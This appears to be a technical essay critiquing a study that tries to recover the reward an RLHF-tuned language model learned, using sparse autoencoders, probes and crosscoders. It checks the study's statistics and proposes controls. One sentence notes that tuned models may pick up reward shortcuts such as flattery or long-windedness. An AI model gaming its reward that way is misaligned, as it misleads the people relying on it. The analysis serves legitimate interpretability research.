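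This check won't catch every mistake. Both SAEs are trained on the same activations with the same kind of penalty for active features, so both may learn the same blend of praise and film titles and match perfectly. The check also doesn't affect the probe, which takes the smaller SAE's whole output as input. Marks and colleagues used the overlap to choose which features GPT-4 would describe.

The SAE has tied weights, meaning its encoder matrix is the transpose of its decoder matrix. Each feature is then an explicit function of the neurons, and its strength depends on how far the activation points along the feature's own direction. The drawback is leakage between overlapping features. For example, if an activation is pure praise at strength 2, a tied encoder gives the blended feature (0.45, 0.89) a strength of about 1.8 before the bias, although no film title is present. An untied encoder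 can learn to correct for this.

In a short comparison on Pythia-160m, tied weights gave a reconstruction loss of 0.053 and untied weights 0.059, with about 29 and 33 active features. On Pythia-70m the losses were 0.030 and 0.036, a difference no bigger than that between two of Marks and colleagues' own runs that seem to have had the same settings. Marks and colleagues suspected that longer training might favour untied weights. Reconstruction loss is a questionable basis for choosing anyway, since Kantamneni and Engels warn in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* that it may be a poor proxy for performance on the tasks people want SAEs for.

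The dictionary's size may matter more than whether its weights are tied. A dictionary with only as many features as the activation has numbers can't represent all the properties that the model can store through superposition. The SAEs in the 2025 tests have between 16,000 and a million features, for activations a few thousand numbers long.

### Three versions of each text

Training the probe requires texts that differ in how much reward they should get and in as little else as possible. For the film reviews, Marks and colleagues took IMDb reviews containing a word from the VADER sentiment lexicon and replaced that word to make positive, neutral and negative versions. Their example is "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful".

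Swapping one word doesn't work for helpfulness or toxicity, so the two DPO tasks used rewritten texts from the HH-RLHF test set. Another language model, LLaMA-3-8b, graded the texts from 1 to 5 for toxicity, danger and bias, and positive, neutral and negative rewrites were then made based on the grades. For the models tuned towards toxicity, the positive and negative versions were exchanged. The labels therefore come from LLaMA's grades, not directly from the preferences used in tuning.

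Marks and colleagues concede that the versions in any one triple may differ in irrelevant ways, but argue that only the intended contrast fits all the labels in a large and varied set. This holds when the other differences vary at random, like the topic of the review, but not when they consistently accompany the contrast. If negative film words tend to be more emphatic than positive ones, or LLaMA's harmless rewrites tend to open with an apology, more triples will only make the pattern clearer. Matching the swapped words for frequency and emphasis would help with the reviews. The rewrites are harder to control because everything in the text can change at once.

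### Distance as a stand-in for reward

Run a text through the policy. At the token x, pass each chosen layer's MLP activations through that layer's smaller SAE, and join the five outputs into one long list A(x). The activation deltas are

Δ⁺ = ‖A(x⁺) − A(x⁰)‖ and Δ⁻ = −‖A(x⁻) − A(x⁰)‖,

where x⁺, x⁰ and x⁻ come from the positive, neutral and negative versions. A distance is never negative. The minus sign is there because the experimenters know which version is the negative one.

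Here is the film example with four features. All the numbers are invented.

| Word | Praise | Criticism | Emphasis | Film talk | Distance from "okay" | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | +3 |
| okay | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | not used |
| awful | 0 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 6 | −6 |

For "great", the differences from "okay" are 2, −1, 2 and 0, which gives a distance of √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3. Marks and colleagues then rescale all the deltas to the range of the reward so that deltas and rewards are comparable. Suppose this halves the deltas, to 1.5 and −3.

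In both rows, emphasis contributes four ninths of the squared distance, although being emphatic is neither good nor bad. This happens because the distance counts every difference between two lists. A rare word could be far from "okay" only because it is rare, and it would then get a large delta.

VADER's scores set the scale of these targets, but otherwise the list supplies only whether each word is positive or negative. If the experimenters had mislabelled "great" as negative, its delta would be −3, because the activations don't affect the sign. The probe therefore learns each word's sign from the labels. Only the sizes of the deltas come from the policy, so only they could reflect what it learned about the difference between a word scored 1.9 and one scored 3.1.

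An alternative is to measure how far each word lies from its neutral partner along a single direction, instead of measuring the total distance between them. The direction is the difference between positive and negative versions, averaged over the whole dataset. Differences unrelated to the contrast mostly cancel out in the average. If "great" and "awful" were the only pair, they would score 1.3 and −5.4. The labels still determine the direction, but a single word can now fall on the wrong side of its neutral partner, which would be informative.

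Another option is to train the probe on VADER's scores for some words and test it on the rest. This is the usual way to train a probe, and it would show directly whether the scores are decodable. But it needs a table of true scores. Activation deltas need only a judgment of which version is better, so they could in principle be used on a model whose reward nobody wrote down.

For the reviews, Marks and colleagues read only the token of the swapped word, in the context of the words before it, and averaged over the pieces if the word was split into several tokens. This suits a reward made of word scores but would be too narrow for helpfulness, so for the DPO tasks they averaged the deltas over all the tokens of the text. Averaging can make a short dangerous passage hard to detect in a long harmless answer. It also requires a rule for pairing up tokens when the rewrites have different lengths,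 and they don't describe one.

A probe can also read a single late token, by which point the model has seen the whole text, or take the maximum over all tokens. Smith and colleagues tried both for harmful requests. The maximum was only slightly better than the token marking the end of the user's message, probably because the model collects information about the request at that token. A reward model that scores whole responses is also normally read at the end, so the last token is a natural place to look for a score of the whole response.

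### Fitting the probe

For the reviews, the probe is a linear regression from A(x) to the rescaled delta:

estimated reward = w·A(x) + b.

In the invented example, weights of 0.5 on praise, −0.5 on criticism and 0 on the other two features, with b = −0.5, give the required 1.5 for "great" and −3 for "awful", and 0 for "okay". For a new word such as "dull", with feature values 1, 3, 1 and 2, the estimate is −1.5. Marks and colleagues compare such estimates with the word's VADER score.

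Many other weights fit the same two words. A probe that uses only emphasis, with a weight of −2.25 and b = 6, also gives exactly 1.5 and −3, but it scores "okay" at 6, well above "great". The neutral versions are not among the training examples, so only a good variety of other positive and negative words can rule this probe out. With 512 features in each of five layers, a probe on Pythia-70m has 2,560 weights that those words must determine. Adding the neutral versions with a target of 0 would be an easy safeguard.

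For the DPO tasks the probe is a logistic regression, which estimates the probability that a text is on the rewarded side:

P(positive) = σ(w·A + b).

With the weights above, "great" would get σ(1.5) = 0.82 and "awful" would get σ(−3) = 0.05. The training label is the sign of the average delta, which discards its size. Since the dataset already supplied that sign, the probe is only a classifier that tells positive rewrites from negative ones.

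The main argument for keeping the probe linear is that a more flexible one, such as a small neural network, could itself compute a text's sentiment from features that only identify the words. The flexible probe might fit better, but we would then learn less about the policy from its success.

### Sparse features or raw activations

The SAE is the most laborious part of the procedure, and a probe could use the raw activations instead. Marks and colleagues used SAEs to make the probe's inputs interpretable, so they could identify which features it associates with reward. They acknowledge that training on raw activations would still support their main claims.

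The paper is inconsistent about the probe's input. It defines the SAE's output as the reconstruction â = W_D·s and says that this output goes into the probe, but elsewhere it calls the inputs SAE features, which would be the strengths s. Both have n entries, so the input's length doesn't show which one is meant. For a linear probe the difference is small, because w·â = (W_Dᵀw)·s, so any weighted sum of the reconstruction is also a weighted sum of the strengths. The deltas would change more, because when features overlap, distances between reconstructions differ from distances between strengths. In both versions, the probe can't use information the SAE discarded.

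Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with five kinds of ordinary probe on the raw activations, using 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. For each task, they built the SAE probe by choosing the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes and fitting a logistic regression to them. They scored each probe by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

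The comparison simulates a practitioner who tries every method and uses the one that does best on validation data. With plenty of balanced training data, that practitioner would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, which would have slightly lowered average test performance. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAEs to help when data are scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled. They varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024, the share of positives from 5% to 95% and the share of wrong labels from none to half, and found no meaningful average improvement under any of these conditions.

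SAE probes also generalized worse to kinds of text that differed from their training data. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. When the sentences were translated into French, the AUC fell to 0.64, and the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all. This is a serious weakness for recovering a reward, because the texts of interest are usually unlike the probe's training data.

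Smith and colleagues found much the same with one harder task, detecting harmful requests, including those disguised with jailbreaks. They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 drawn from different datasets and with different jailbreaks. An ordinary linear probe reached an AUC of 0.999 on the test examples. Probes on single SAE features could not fit the training data, and probes on about 20 features fitted it but did distinctly worse on the test examples. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap.

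They also fitted an ordinary linear probe to the SAE's reconstructions, which is the method Marks and colleagues' definition describes. It scored 0.0018 lower than a probe on the raw activations on familiar test data, and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar examples. The SAE had discarded information about harmfulness that the probe hardly needed for the familiar data but did need for the unfamiliar examples. Nobody has reported the same measurement for reward, though it would be easy to make by fitting a probe to both the raw activations and the reconstructions and comparing the scores.

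A team at Anthropic found that SAE probes had a slight advantage on one dataset when they used each feature's maximum over all the tokens of a text. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their tasks and found that most of the apparent advantage came from using more tokens. SAE probes on the last token beat ordinary probes only 2.2% of the time. Taking the maximum raised this to 19.6%, but the ordinary probes still used only the last token. When the ordinary probes could also use the whole text, by learning which tokens to attend to, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

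Researchers disagree about what such tests show about SAEs. Sam Marks (not the Luke Marks of the film-review study) argued in reply to the DeepMind report that even a perfect SAE might not produce better classifiers. He thinks the experiments test a separate claim, that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. He would consider it a fairer test to let people look at the features and exclude the irrelevant ones. A member of the DeepMind team answered that harmful intent is a concept people need to detect, so a large gap still counts against SAEs.

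Another reader, commenting in the same thread as Marks, pointed out that the model may use a concept that is close to the human label but not identical to it. An ordinary probe trained on human labels will find the best match to those labels, so an SAE feature that scores lower could be following the model's own version of the concept. This applies directly to reward, because if a policy learned a slightly wrong version of its reward, a recovery method should find that version. This is a good reason not to choose a method on accuracy alone, but it doesn't support using the SAE probe that Marks and colleagues built, which also takes its signs from human labels or LLaMA's grades.

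SAE features have been most useful for finding faults in the data. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of their best features for separating harmless from harmful requests responded to question marks. It separated them well because only the harmless set contained questions. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that separated human from AI-written text with an AUC of 0.82 and responded mostly to punctuation. The AI texts in that dataset more often ended in a full stop. They then found the same fault without an SAE by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and looking at where it responded most strongly. The rewrites in the helpfulness and toxicity tasks could easily contain similar cues, and researchers could use either method to look for them before interpreting the probe's accuracy.

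## What the probe found, and whether it read the reward

The probe's estimates of the word scores were little better than guesses. Marks and colleagues compared them with the true VADER scores by computing Kendall's tau for each model and counting how often the estimate had the right sign.

| Probe | Tau | p-value | Pairs in the right order | Positive words with the right sign | Negative words with the right sign |
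|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.042 | 0.26 | 52% | 81.4% | 92.2% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.093 | 0.014 | 55% | 82.4% | 90.6% |
| GPT-Neo-125m | 0.023 | 0.48 | 51% | 76.4% | 84.2% |
| Untrained | −0.037 | 0.55 | 48% | – | – |

The untrained probe is a linear regression with random weights. The pair percentages follow from the formula (1 + tau)/2 and are not in the paper.

The p-value is the probability of a tau at least this far from zero if the estimates had nothing to do with the scores. Only Pythia-160m's is below the usual threshold of 0.05, and it stays just below after a correction for testing three models (3 × 0.014 = 0.042). Marks and colleagues call this correlation "strongly significant" and then "high". The p-value is decent evidence that the tau isn't zero, but the tau is tiny. Given two words, the probe picks the higher-scoring one 55 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance.

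The signs look much better. A probe that labeled every word positive would get all the positive words right and all the negative ones wrong, so the percentages correct for the two groups would add up to 100. For GPT-Neo-125m they add up to 161, and for the Pythia models to 173 or more.

On the two DPO tasks, the probes' accuracy ran from 99.90% to 100.00% for the models tuned to be helpful and harmless, and from 99.80% to 99.90% for those tuned towards toxicity. Marks and colleagues conclude that their probes can use only five MLP layers to learn what RLHF taught a model, and that the weak taus reflect how hard it is to recover a separate score for every word.

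### Taus and signs that do not fit together

A probe that gets the sign right this often should have a much higher tau. In a mixed pair, with one positive and one negative word, GPT-Neo's probe gets both signs right, and therefore the order right, with a probability of about 0.764 × 0.842 = 0.64. It gets both signs wrong, and therefore the order wrong, with a probability of 0.04. Otherwise the two estimates have the same sign, and we can treat the order as a coin toss, so tau for mixed pairs alone is about 0.61. If half of all pairs are mixed and the probe orders the rest at random, the overall tau should be about 0.30, but it is 0.023. The same calculation, which is not in the paper, gives 0.37 for each of the Pythia models.

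The examples in the paper support the same conclusion. For GPT-Neo-125m, Marks and colleagues list eleven words, including "precious" and "bad", which they describe as randomly sampled. A hand count of their 55 pairs gives 41 in the right order, 10 in the wrong order and 4 ties, for a tau of 31/55 = 0.56. A list of thirty words gives 314 right, 95 wrong and 26 ties, for a tau of 0.50.

The longer list is probably not a fair sample. The proceedings version describes it as random, but it contains opposites such as "yes" and "no", "friend" and "foe", and "won" and "lost", and clear-cut words like these would make the probe look better than it is. Even so, if the overall tau were really 0.023, thirty randomly chosen words would reach 0.50 well under once in a thousand tries.

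The p-values suggest that a lopsided word list does not explain the gap. Marks and colleagues mention that their training data are highly imbalanced, and if nearly all the tested words were positive, few pairs would be mixed. But we can roughly estimate the number of words, n, from a tau and its p-value, because when two rankings of n words are unrelated, tau varies around zero with a standard deviation of roughly 2/(3√n). For GPT-Neo-125m, this gives about 420 words. A separate test on negative words only gave a tau of 0.097 and a p-value of 0.078, which implies about 150 words. If both tests drew on the same list, about a third of it was negative and nearly half of the pairs were mixed. An overall tau of 0.023 would then require the probe to rank the positive words mostly backwards, with a tau of about −0.6. In the thirty-word list, it ranks the positive words more or less at random, with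 48 pairs right and 54 wrong.

Most likely, either the calculation contains a mistake or the taus and the sign percentages come from different data. Marks and colleagues describe the tau in the main text as a comparison across words in the VADER lexicon, but in a table caption as a comparison "over many outputs". Their code is public, so rerunning it should settle the question. Until someone does, neither 0.023 nor 0.30 is a reliable figure for the probe's performance.

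Nearly all of the probe's success on the printed words comes from getting the sign right, so the discrepancy matters less than it might seem for whether the probe recovered the table.

| Printed list | Mixed pairs: right, wrong | Same-sign pairs: right, wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven words | 30, 0 | 11, 10 |
| Thirty words | 214, 9 | 100, 86 |

Among words of the same sign, the probe's scores hardly follow VADER's. "Best", "masterpiece", "brilliant" and "amazing" have the highest VADER scores in the longer list, from 2.8 to 3.2, but the probe gives them 1.3 to 1.7. It gives 1.9 or more to "like", "yes" and "interesting", which VADER scores between 1.5 and 1.7. The probe also rates "boring" as worse than "disaster", though their VADER scores are −1.3 and −3.1. This may be because "boring" is harsher when said of a film than in general use, but one word is weak evidence.

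The test on negative words was meant to address this by checking whether the probe could rank words within one sign. The taus were 0.02 for Pythia-70m (p = 0.73), 0.104 for Pythia-160m (p = 0.081) and 0.097 for GPT-Neo-125m (p = 0.078), so at best the probe orders about 55% of negative pairs correctly. In one version of the paper, Marks and colleagues report a "significant correlation in two of the three tested models", but none of the p-values is below 0.05. The proceedings version has the same numbers without the claim.

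So under either interpretation, the taus give little evidence that the probe recovered the scores themselves. It mostly separates good words from bad ones, a distinction it learned from the experimenters' labels.

### Opposite rewards, the same accuracy

The DPO probes depend on those labels even more, since they predict only the sign. Harmless rewrites counted as positive for the models tuned to be helpful and harmless, while toxic rewrites counted as positive for the models tuned towards toxicity. The two rewards are opposites, yet Pythia-70m's probe scored 99.92% for one and 99.88% for the other.

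A logistic regression fits equally well when its two labels are exchanged, whatever the model has learned. If weights w and an offset b separate the harmless rewrites from the toxic ones, then −w and −b separate them equally well with the labels exchanged, because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z). Exchanging the labels for the Pythia-70m that was tuned to be harmless would therefore give an equally accurate detector of a reward for toxicity, a reward this model never received. The probe's accuracy shows that the two kinds of text are separable in the activations, but not which kind tuning rewarded.

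A defender of the method could answer that the experimenters already knew which texts the tuning favoured and wanted to see whether the model represented the distinction. That is reasonable, but it makes the finding much weaker. Telling toxic text from polite text helps a language model predict the next word, so the model may well represent the distinction before any tuning. Testing whether the probe read the reward would require changing the reward while keeping the texts and labels fixed.

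The probe's 99.9% accuracy is also far too high for predicting human preferences between ordinary responses, since InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Sorting LLaMA's rewrites must be far easier than judging which of two answers people would prefer.

Marks and colleagues give a hint of how easy the classification was. For GPT-Neo-125m, they ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The first direction accounted for 97% of the variance in the probe's inputs, and the two classes differed mainly along it. They take this as evidence that the data have enough structure for accurate classification. But when one direction accounts for nearly all the variance, the two sets of texts may differ in something crude, such as length, format or a stock opening phrase. One could easily check this by training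 a classifier on only the length and first few words of each text, without a language model. If that classifier also scored in the high nineties, we could learn very little about the policy from the probe's accuracy.

### The missing baseline

The only baseline for the word scores is the untrained probe, which tests whether training the probe improved the scores but not whether training the policy did. Testing the effect of the policy's training would require repeating the whole procedure on the base model, with the same words and labels and with SAEs trained on the base model's own activations. If the base model also gave a tau of 0.09, RLHF would not explain Pythia-160m's result.

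One set of random weights is a weak check even on the probe, because another draw would give a different tau. The baseline's p-value of 0.55 also implies that it covered only about 120 words, compared with about 310 for Pythia-160m. On those estimates, the difference between Pythia-160m's tau of 0.093 and the baseline's −0.037 is about 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance.

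A probe on a tuned policy could easily pick up values that were there before RLHF. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading open-weight reward models and found that their values differed depending on the language model each was built on. Those built on Meta's Llama favoured "agency" and those built on Google's Gemma favoured "communion", psychologists' terms for, roughly, getting ahead and getting along. Developers had trained these models specifically to score responses, but the scores still reflected pretraining.

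Marks and colleagues compare a tuned model with its base once, in the side experiment that used a sentiment classifier as the reward. GPT-4 described 50 features from the tuned Pythia-70m, ten per layer. The paper reports that 21 of these descriptions concerned "opinions or reviews" of films, while 13 of those for the base model concerned "sentiment", so the two counts may not measure the same thing. If these were random samples, a difference that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time.

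Marks and colleagues themselves doubt the figure of 13, because a quarter of a general language model's features are unlikely to be about opinions of films. They suspect the data, since GPT-4 saw only text from film reviews, where a feature for criticism of any kind would have looked like a feature for criticism of films.

### Checking the probe against GPT-4's features

To validate the word-score probes, Marks and colleagues used a separate method to identify features relevant to the tuning task. GPT-4 described the features that matched best across each layer's two dictionaries, then judged whether each description was relevant to the task. The researchers counted how often the relevant features were active on inputs for which the probe predicted a delta above 3, meaning strong positive feedback. They then set those features to zero and measured the average reward of 1,000 completions.

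| Model | Relevant features active | Average feature active | Ratio | Reward before ablation | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 19.0% | 9.1% | 2.1 | 2.07 | 1.96 |
| Pythia-160m | 19.7% | 4.1% | 4.8 | 1.95 | 1.69 |
| GPT-Neo-125m | 13.9% | 4.2% | 3.3 | 1.43 | 1.43 |

Marks and colleagues describe the relevant features as "between two and three times" as likely to go with positive feedback. This understates their result, since their percentages give ratios of 2.1 to 4.8.

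Even the larger ratios aren't enough to support the argument, because nobody counted how often the same features were active when the probe predicted *negative* feedback. In the side experiment, GPT-4 described one feature as "film-related content and reviews". GPT-4 may count a feature like that as relevant, but it will be active throughout a film review whether the reviewer loved the film or hated it, and more often than the average feature on almost any text from IMDb. Features for criticism are also a problem, because they are clearly relevant to the task but should be inactive when the feedback is positive.

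A small human study supports GPT-4's descriptions. Two of the paper's co-authors served as annotators, each answering 40 questions about features of Pythia-70m. Each question showed the texts that activated a feature most strongly, along with GPT-4's description of it, three descriptions of other features, and the option "none of the above". The annotators chose GPT-4's description 67.5% and 70% of the time, and "none" 20% and 22.5% of the time. When they chose a description, it was GPT-4's in 27 of 32 cases for one annotator and 28 of 31 for the other. The descriptions therefore seem at least partly accurate, but the annotators didn't check GPT-4's separate judgments about whether the features were related to reward.

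The ablations are better evidence because they intervene on the model. Removing the relevant features lowered the average reward by 5% in Pythia-70m and 13% in Pythia-160m, and had no effect in GPT-Neo-125m. Because the reward divides the sum of word scores by five, the drop of 0.26 in Pythia-160m equals 1.3 points of word score per review, a little less than the score of one "like". This may understate the effect, because the score includes the review's opening words, which the model didn't write and ablation can't change.

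It is hard to say more without two missing numbers. The first is the base model's reward on the same openings, which would show how much tuning added. If tuning raised Pythia-160m's reward from 1.6 to 1.95, the ablation removed most of the gain, but if the reward started at 0.5, the ablation removed less than a fifth of the gain. The second is the effect of removing the same number of randomly chosen features. This matters because zeroing any set of features can make a small model write worse, and worse text may contain fewer words of praise. GPT-Neo's result is also a puzzle for the method, because its relevant features were active three times as often as average, yet removing them did not change the reward.

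### A poor probe or a policy that never learned the scores

Marks and colleagues attribute the weak taus to a probe that is too simple, a policy that never learned the scores of rare words, fine-grained scores, and imbalanced training data. Their evidence about rare words is a plot of the probe's error for each word against how often the tuned Pythia-160m produces that word, which shows smaller errors for common words.

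The policy may have learned common words better, but a poor probe could produce the same pattern. A word that is rare in the policy's reviews is usually rare in other text too, so the base model will represent it less well, and the SAE and the probe will have seen fewer examples of it. Separating these explanations would require testing the probe on words that are common in ordinary English but were rare during tuning. If the probe did badly on those as well, lack of feedback would be the better explanation.

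The policy's word choices offer a more direct test. Marks and colleagues started tuning with a penalty weight, β, of 0.5. If β stayed there and tuning reached its optimum, tuning should have multiplied the probability of a review containing "precious", relative to the same review with an unscored word in its place, by e^(2.7/5/0.5), or about 2.9. Anyone with both the original and tuned models can measure this factor. If it is close to 2.9, the policy learned to favour "precious", and the probe's reading of −0.81 is wrong. If it is close to 1, the policy never learned the score, at least not in a way that affects what it writes.

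A factor of 2.9 for "precious" could still come from a general habit of using positive words. Comparing words of the same sign would help show whether the policy learned individual scores. Replacing "funny" with "masterpiece" should raise a review's relative probability by a factor of only 1.6, so the measurement would need many pairs of words and many reviews. It would be worth making before building a better probe, because if the policy treats "funny" and "masterpiece" alike, there may be no difference for any probe to find.

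If a probe trained on VADER scores instead of distances ranked unseen positive words well, the problem would be the distances. That result would not show where the information came from, because the base model may rank the words just as well.

Marks and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can identify which features are associated with positive feedback, but not how those features relate to one another or how they affect the feedback the model predicts. So even a successful probe would not show whether the policy computes anything like a score.

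### Work since 2024

No independent replication seems to have appeared by October 2026. Several groups have since applied SAEs to reward models instead of policies. *SAFER* (2025) uses them to find safety-related features, which then guide the choice of preference data to corrupt or clean. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, by Zhang, Shi and colleagues, also aims to make the reward model easier to understand. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* uses SAEs to isolate the brittle features that its authors suspect make reward models give inconsistent judgments when someone paraphrases a response or inserts an irrelevant pattern.

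A reward model is easier to study than a policy because it scores any text, so researchers can check directly whether a feature affects the score. None of this work shows how much of the score a policy learned. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) comes closer to that question. It starts from the premise that complex reward functions can make it hard to see what a model is being trained towards, and that models may pick up shortcuts such as flattery or long-windedness.

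The most obvious next experiment was to train on the differences between the base model's activations and the tuned model's. In April 2024, Amir Abdullah, one of the paper's authors, opened a request to support this in the project's GitHub repository, Apart Research's *Interpreting-Reward-Models*. The published paper contains no results from such training.

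## Separating what tuning added from what the base model had

In 2023, Marks and colleagues compared the features of tuned and base models in two ways, and neither comparison shows that tuning added a representation of the reward. In one, they counted film-opinion features from the side experiment with the sentiment classifier and found 21 of 50 in the tuned Pythia-70m and 13 of 50 in the base model. If the features were random draws, a gap this large would arise by chance 9% of the time, or 14% with the usual correction for small counts. But Marks and colleagues chose the ten features in each layer that matched best across the two dictionaries, and eight of the 21 came from a single layer.

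The descriptions fit the reward poorly, too. The classifier rewarded positive reviews, but only one of the tuned model's 50 descriptions mentions a positive critique, while three mention negative sentiment or criticism and nothing positive. Most of the others concern titles, people's names, talk about films in general, or broken-up words. This mismatch isn't conclusive, because a policy could use a feature for criticism to avoid criticism. But someone who saw only the list would struggle to tell which kind of review the classifier rewarded.

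For the other comparison, they used models tuned on the VADER word table. They added up the absolute VADER scores of the words in GPT-4's descriptions, reasoning that a model that had learned the table would have more features relevant to it.

| Model | Base total | Tuned total | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 58.1 | 90.9 | 56% |
| Pythia-160m | 43.4 | 68.1 | 57% |
| Pythia-410m | 58.5 | 80.6 | 38% |

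The totals rose in all three models, but they depend on GPT-4's choice of words. The scores are absolute values, so a description that mentions disgust counts as much as one that mentions equally strong praise. "Like" scores 1.5, so the whole gap for Pythia-70m could be produced if 22 more of the tuned model's descriptions happened to contain a phrase such as "words like". In a LessWrong post on the same experiments, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues call this a "fairly primitive metric". They doubt that 150 features are an accurate sample, and suggest weighting each feature by how active it is.

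### Why a feature that tracks reward may predate tuning

Film reviews are common on the internet, and a base model predicts them better if it tracks whether the reviewer likes the film. A feature that tracks this will correlate with a reward for positive words even before RLHF. Tuning can then increase the reward by making the policy act on this existing feature, so there is little need for a new one.

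PPO and similar methods also train the policy on responses it generates itself, so they can reinforce only what the policy already does at least occasionally. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning leaves large parts of a model unchanged, while fine-tuning on human-written examples often changes weights throughout. The paper attributes this difference mainly to the training text, which in reinforcement learning is close to what the model would have generated anyway.

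*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) finds a similar pattern in features. It compares base models, including Qwen3-4B-Base, with versions tuned on examples and versions tuned by reinforcement learning. Training on examples produced many features strongly specific to the tuned model. Reinforcement learning produced far fewer, and mostly changed the strength of features that all the versions shared.

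Tuning can give a feature the base model already had more influence without making it more active. Suppose a praise feature has an activation of 2 on a token both before and after RLHF, but after RLHF the later layers respond to it by raising the probability of "masterpiece" twice as much. Comparing activations at the praise feature's layer would show no difference, even though the policy had learned to respond more strongly to it.

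A fair comparison of the base and tuned models uses the same text for both. If each model processes its own reviews, the tuned model's praise feature will be more active simply because its reviews contain more praise.

### Matching two dictionaries

The most obvious way to compare models is to train an SAE on each and match their features by cosine similarity. A feature in the tuned model counts as new if nothing in the base model's dictionary points in nearly the same direction. (Marks and colleagues matched features this way only within each model.)

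Two SAEs can learn different features even when the two models' activations are identical. Suppose the base model's SAE learns separate features for praise, (0.8, 0.6), and film titles, (−0.6, 0.8), while the tuned model's SAE learns a blend of them, (0.45, 0.89). The blend's closest match is praise, with a cosine similarity of 0.89. With a cutoff of 0.9, the blend would count as new, even though tuning had not changed the activations.

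In practice the disagreement can be much larger. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, trained five types of SAE on the same pool of activations and compared the directions of the features that had grown most during training. Even among the types that allow only a few active features at a time, the best matches had a cosine similarity of about 0.30, compared with 0.05 for random directions. Different types of SAE probably disagree more than two runs of one type. Still, anyone who matches dictionaries should first train two SAEs on the base model alone and count the features that fail to match.

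### Crosscoders and false "new" features

A crosscoder learns one dictionary from both models at once, so there is no need for matching. Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced this use of crosscoders in 2024. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that the method can badly overstate how much tuning added.

For a text x, the crosscoder computes one list of strengths f and rebuilds both models' activations from it:

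ĥ_base(x) = Σ f_j(x) · d_j,base + b_base, and ĥ_chat(x) = Σ f_j(x) · d_j,chat + b_chat.

Each feature j has one strength but two directions, one per model. If only the chat model uses the feature, its base direction should shrink to length zero. The standard score for this is

Δ_norm = ½ · (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖)).

The score is 0.5 when a feature's base and chat directions are equally long and 1 when the base direction has zero length. Minder and colleagues call a feature "chat-only" if its score is at least 0.9.

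The original crosscoder's sparsity loss, f_j · (‖d_j,base‖ + ‖d_j,chat‖) summed over the features, can delete a weak feature from the base side altogether. Suppose that wherever praise occurs, it has strength 2 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, and that the penalty has a weight of 1. If the crosscoder reconstructs x units of praise where a units are present, the loss is (x − a)² + x. This is lowest at x = a − 0.5, or at zero if a is less than 0.5. The crosscoder therefore reconstructs 1.5 units for the chat model and none for the base model, so praise looks chat-only although tuning merely amplified it. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage. It is a particular problem when looking for a learned reward, because we would expect RLHF to amplify existing features.

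Another artefact, latent decoupling, occurs when the base side represents the same concept with different features. In the simplest case, the crosscoder splits one shared feature into two. A shared praise feature at strength 1, with a direction of length 1 in each model, has a penalty of 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. Separate base-only and chat-only praise features have a penalty of 1 each, so the loss doesn't favour the shared version over the split one. If the crosscoder learns the split version, the chat-only feature looks like something tuning added. Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

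To detect false chat-only features, they find the multiple β of the feature that best fits each model's activations h:

β = the value that minimises Σ ‖β · f_j(x) · d_j,chat − h(x)‖².

They then divide the base model's β by the chat model's. In the praise example the ratio is 0.4/2 = 0.2, so the base model has the feature at a fifth of the chat model's strength. The ratio would be near 0 for a truly new feature and near 1 for a fully shared one. Computing the ratio separately for the part of the base activations that the crosscoder reconstructs and the part it misses shows which artefact is responsible.

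A BatchTopK crosscoder fixes this by removing the penalty on the lengths of the directions from the loss. It keeps only the features with the largest contributions, a fixed average number per input, and sets the others to zero. Shrinking a base direction then no longer lowers the loss, and splitting praise into two features uses up two places instead of one.

Minder and colleagues tried both losses on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The original loss produced 3,176 chat-only features, most of which failed the ratio test, while most of those from the BatchTopK crosscoder passed. They then added sets of these features to the base model's activations, ran the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured the KL divergence between the resulting next-word predictions and the chat model's normal ones. Near the start of a response, adding the half of the BatchTopK features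 with the higher Δ_norm reduced the divergence by 50%, while adding the other half reduced it by 6%. With the original loss, features with a high Δ_norm did no better than the rest, and sometimes worse.

Many of the surviving features are plausible effects of chat training. Some respond to harmful requests, false statements by the user or questions about the model's own feelings, and 40% respond mostly to the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. The comparison does not link these features to a reward, because a chat model has also had instruction training. The dictionary is also incomplete, since over whole responses the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference in behaviour as the features did.

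A BatchTopK crosscoder also can't distinguish a feature that tuning created from an old one that now responds to different text. Minder and colleagues list this as an open problem. They add that earlier studies mostly suggest fine-tuning repurposes existing abilities, but that conclusive evidence is still missing.

### One dictionary for a whole training run

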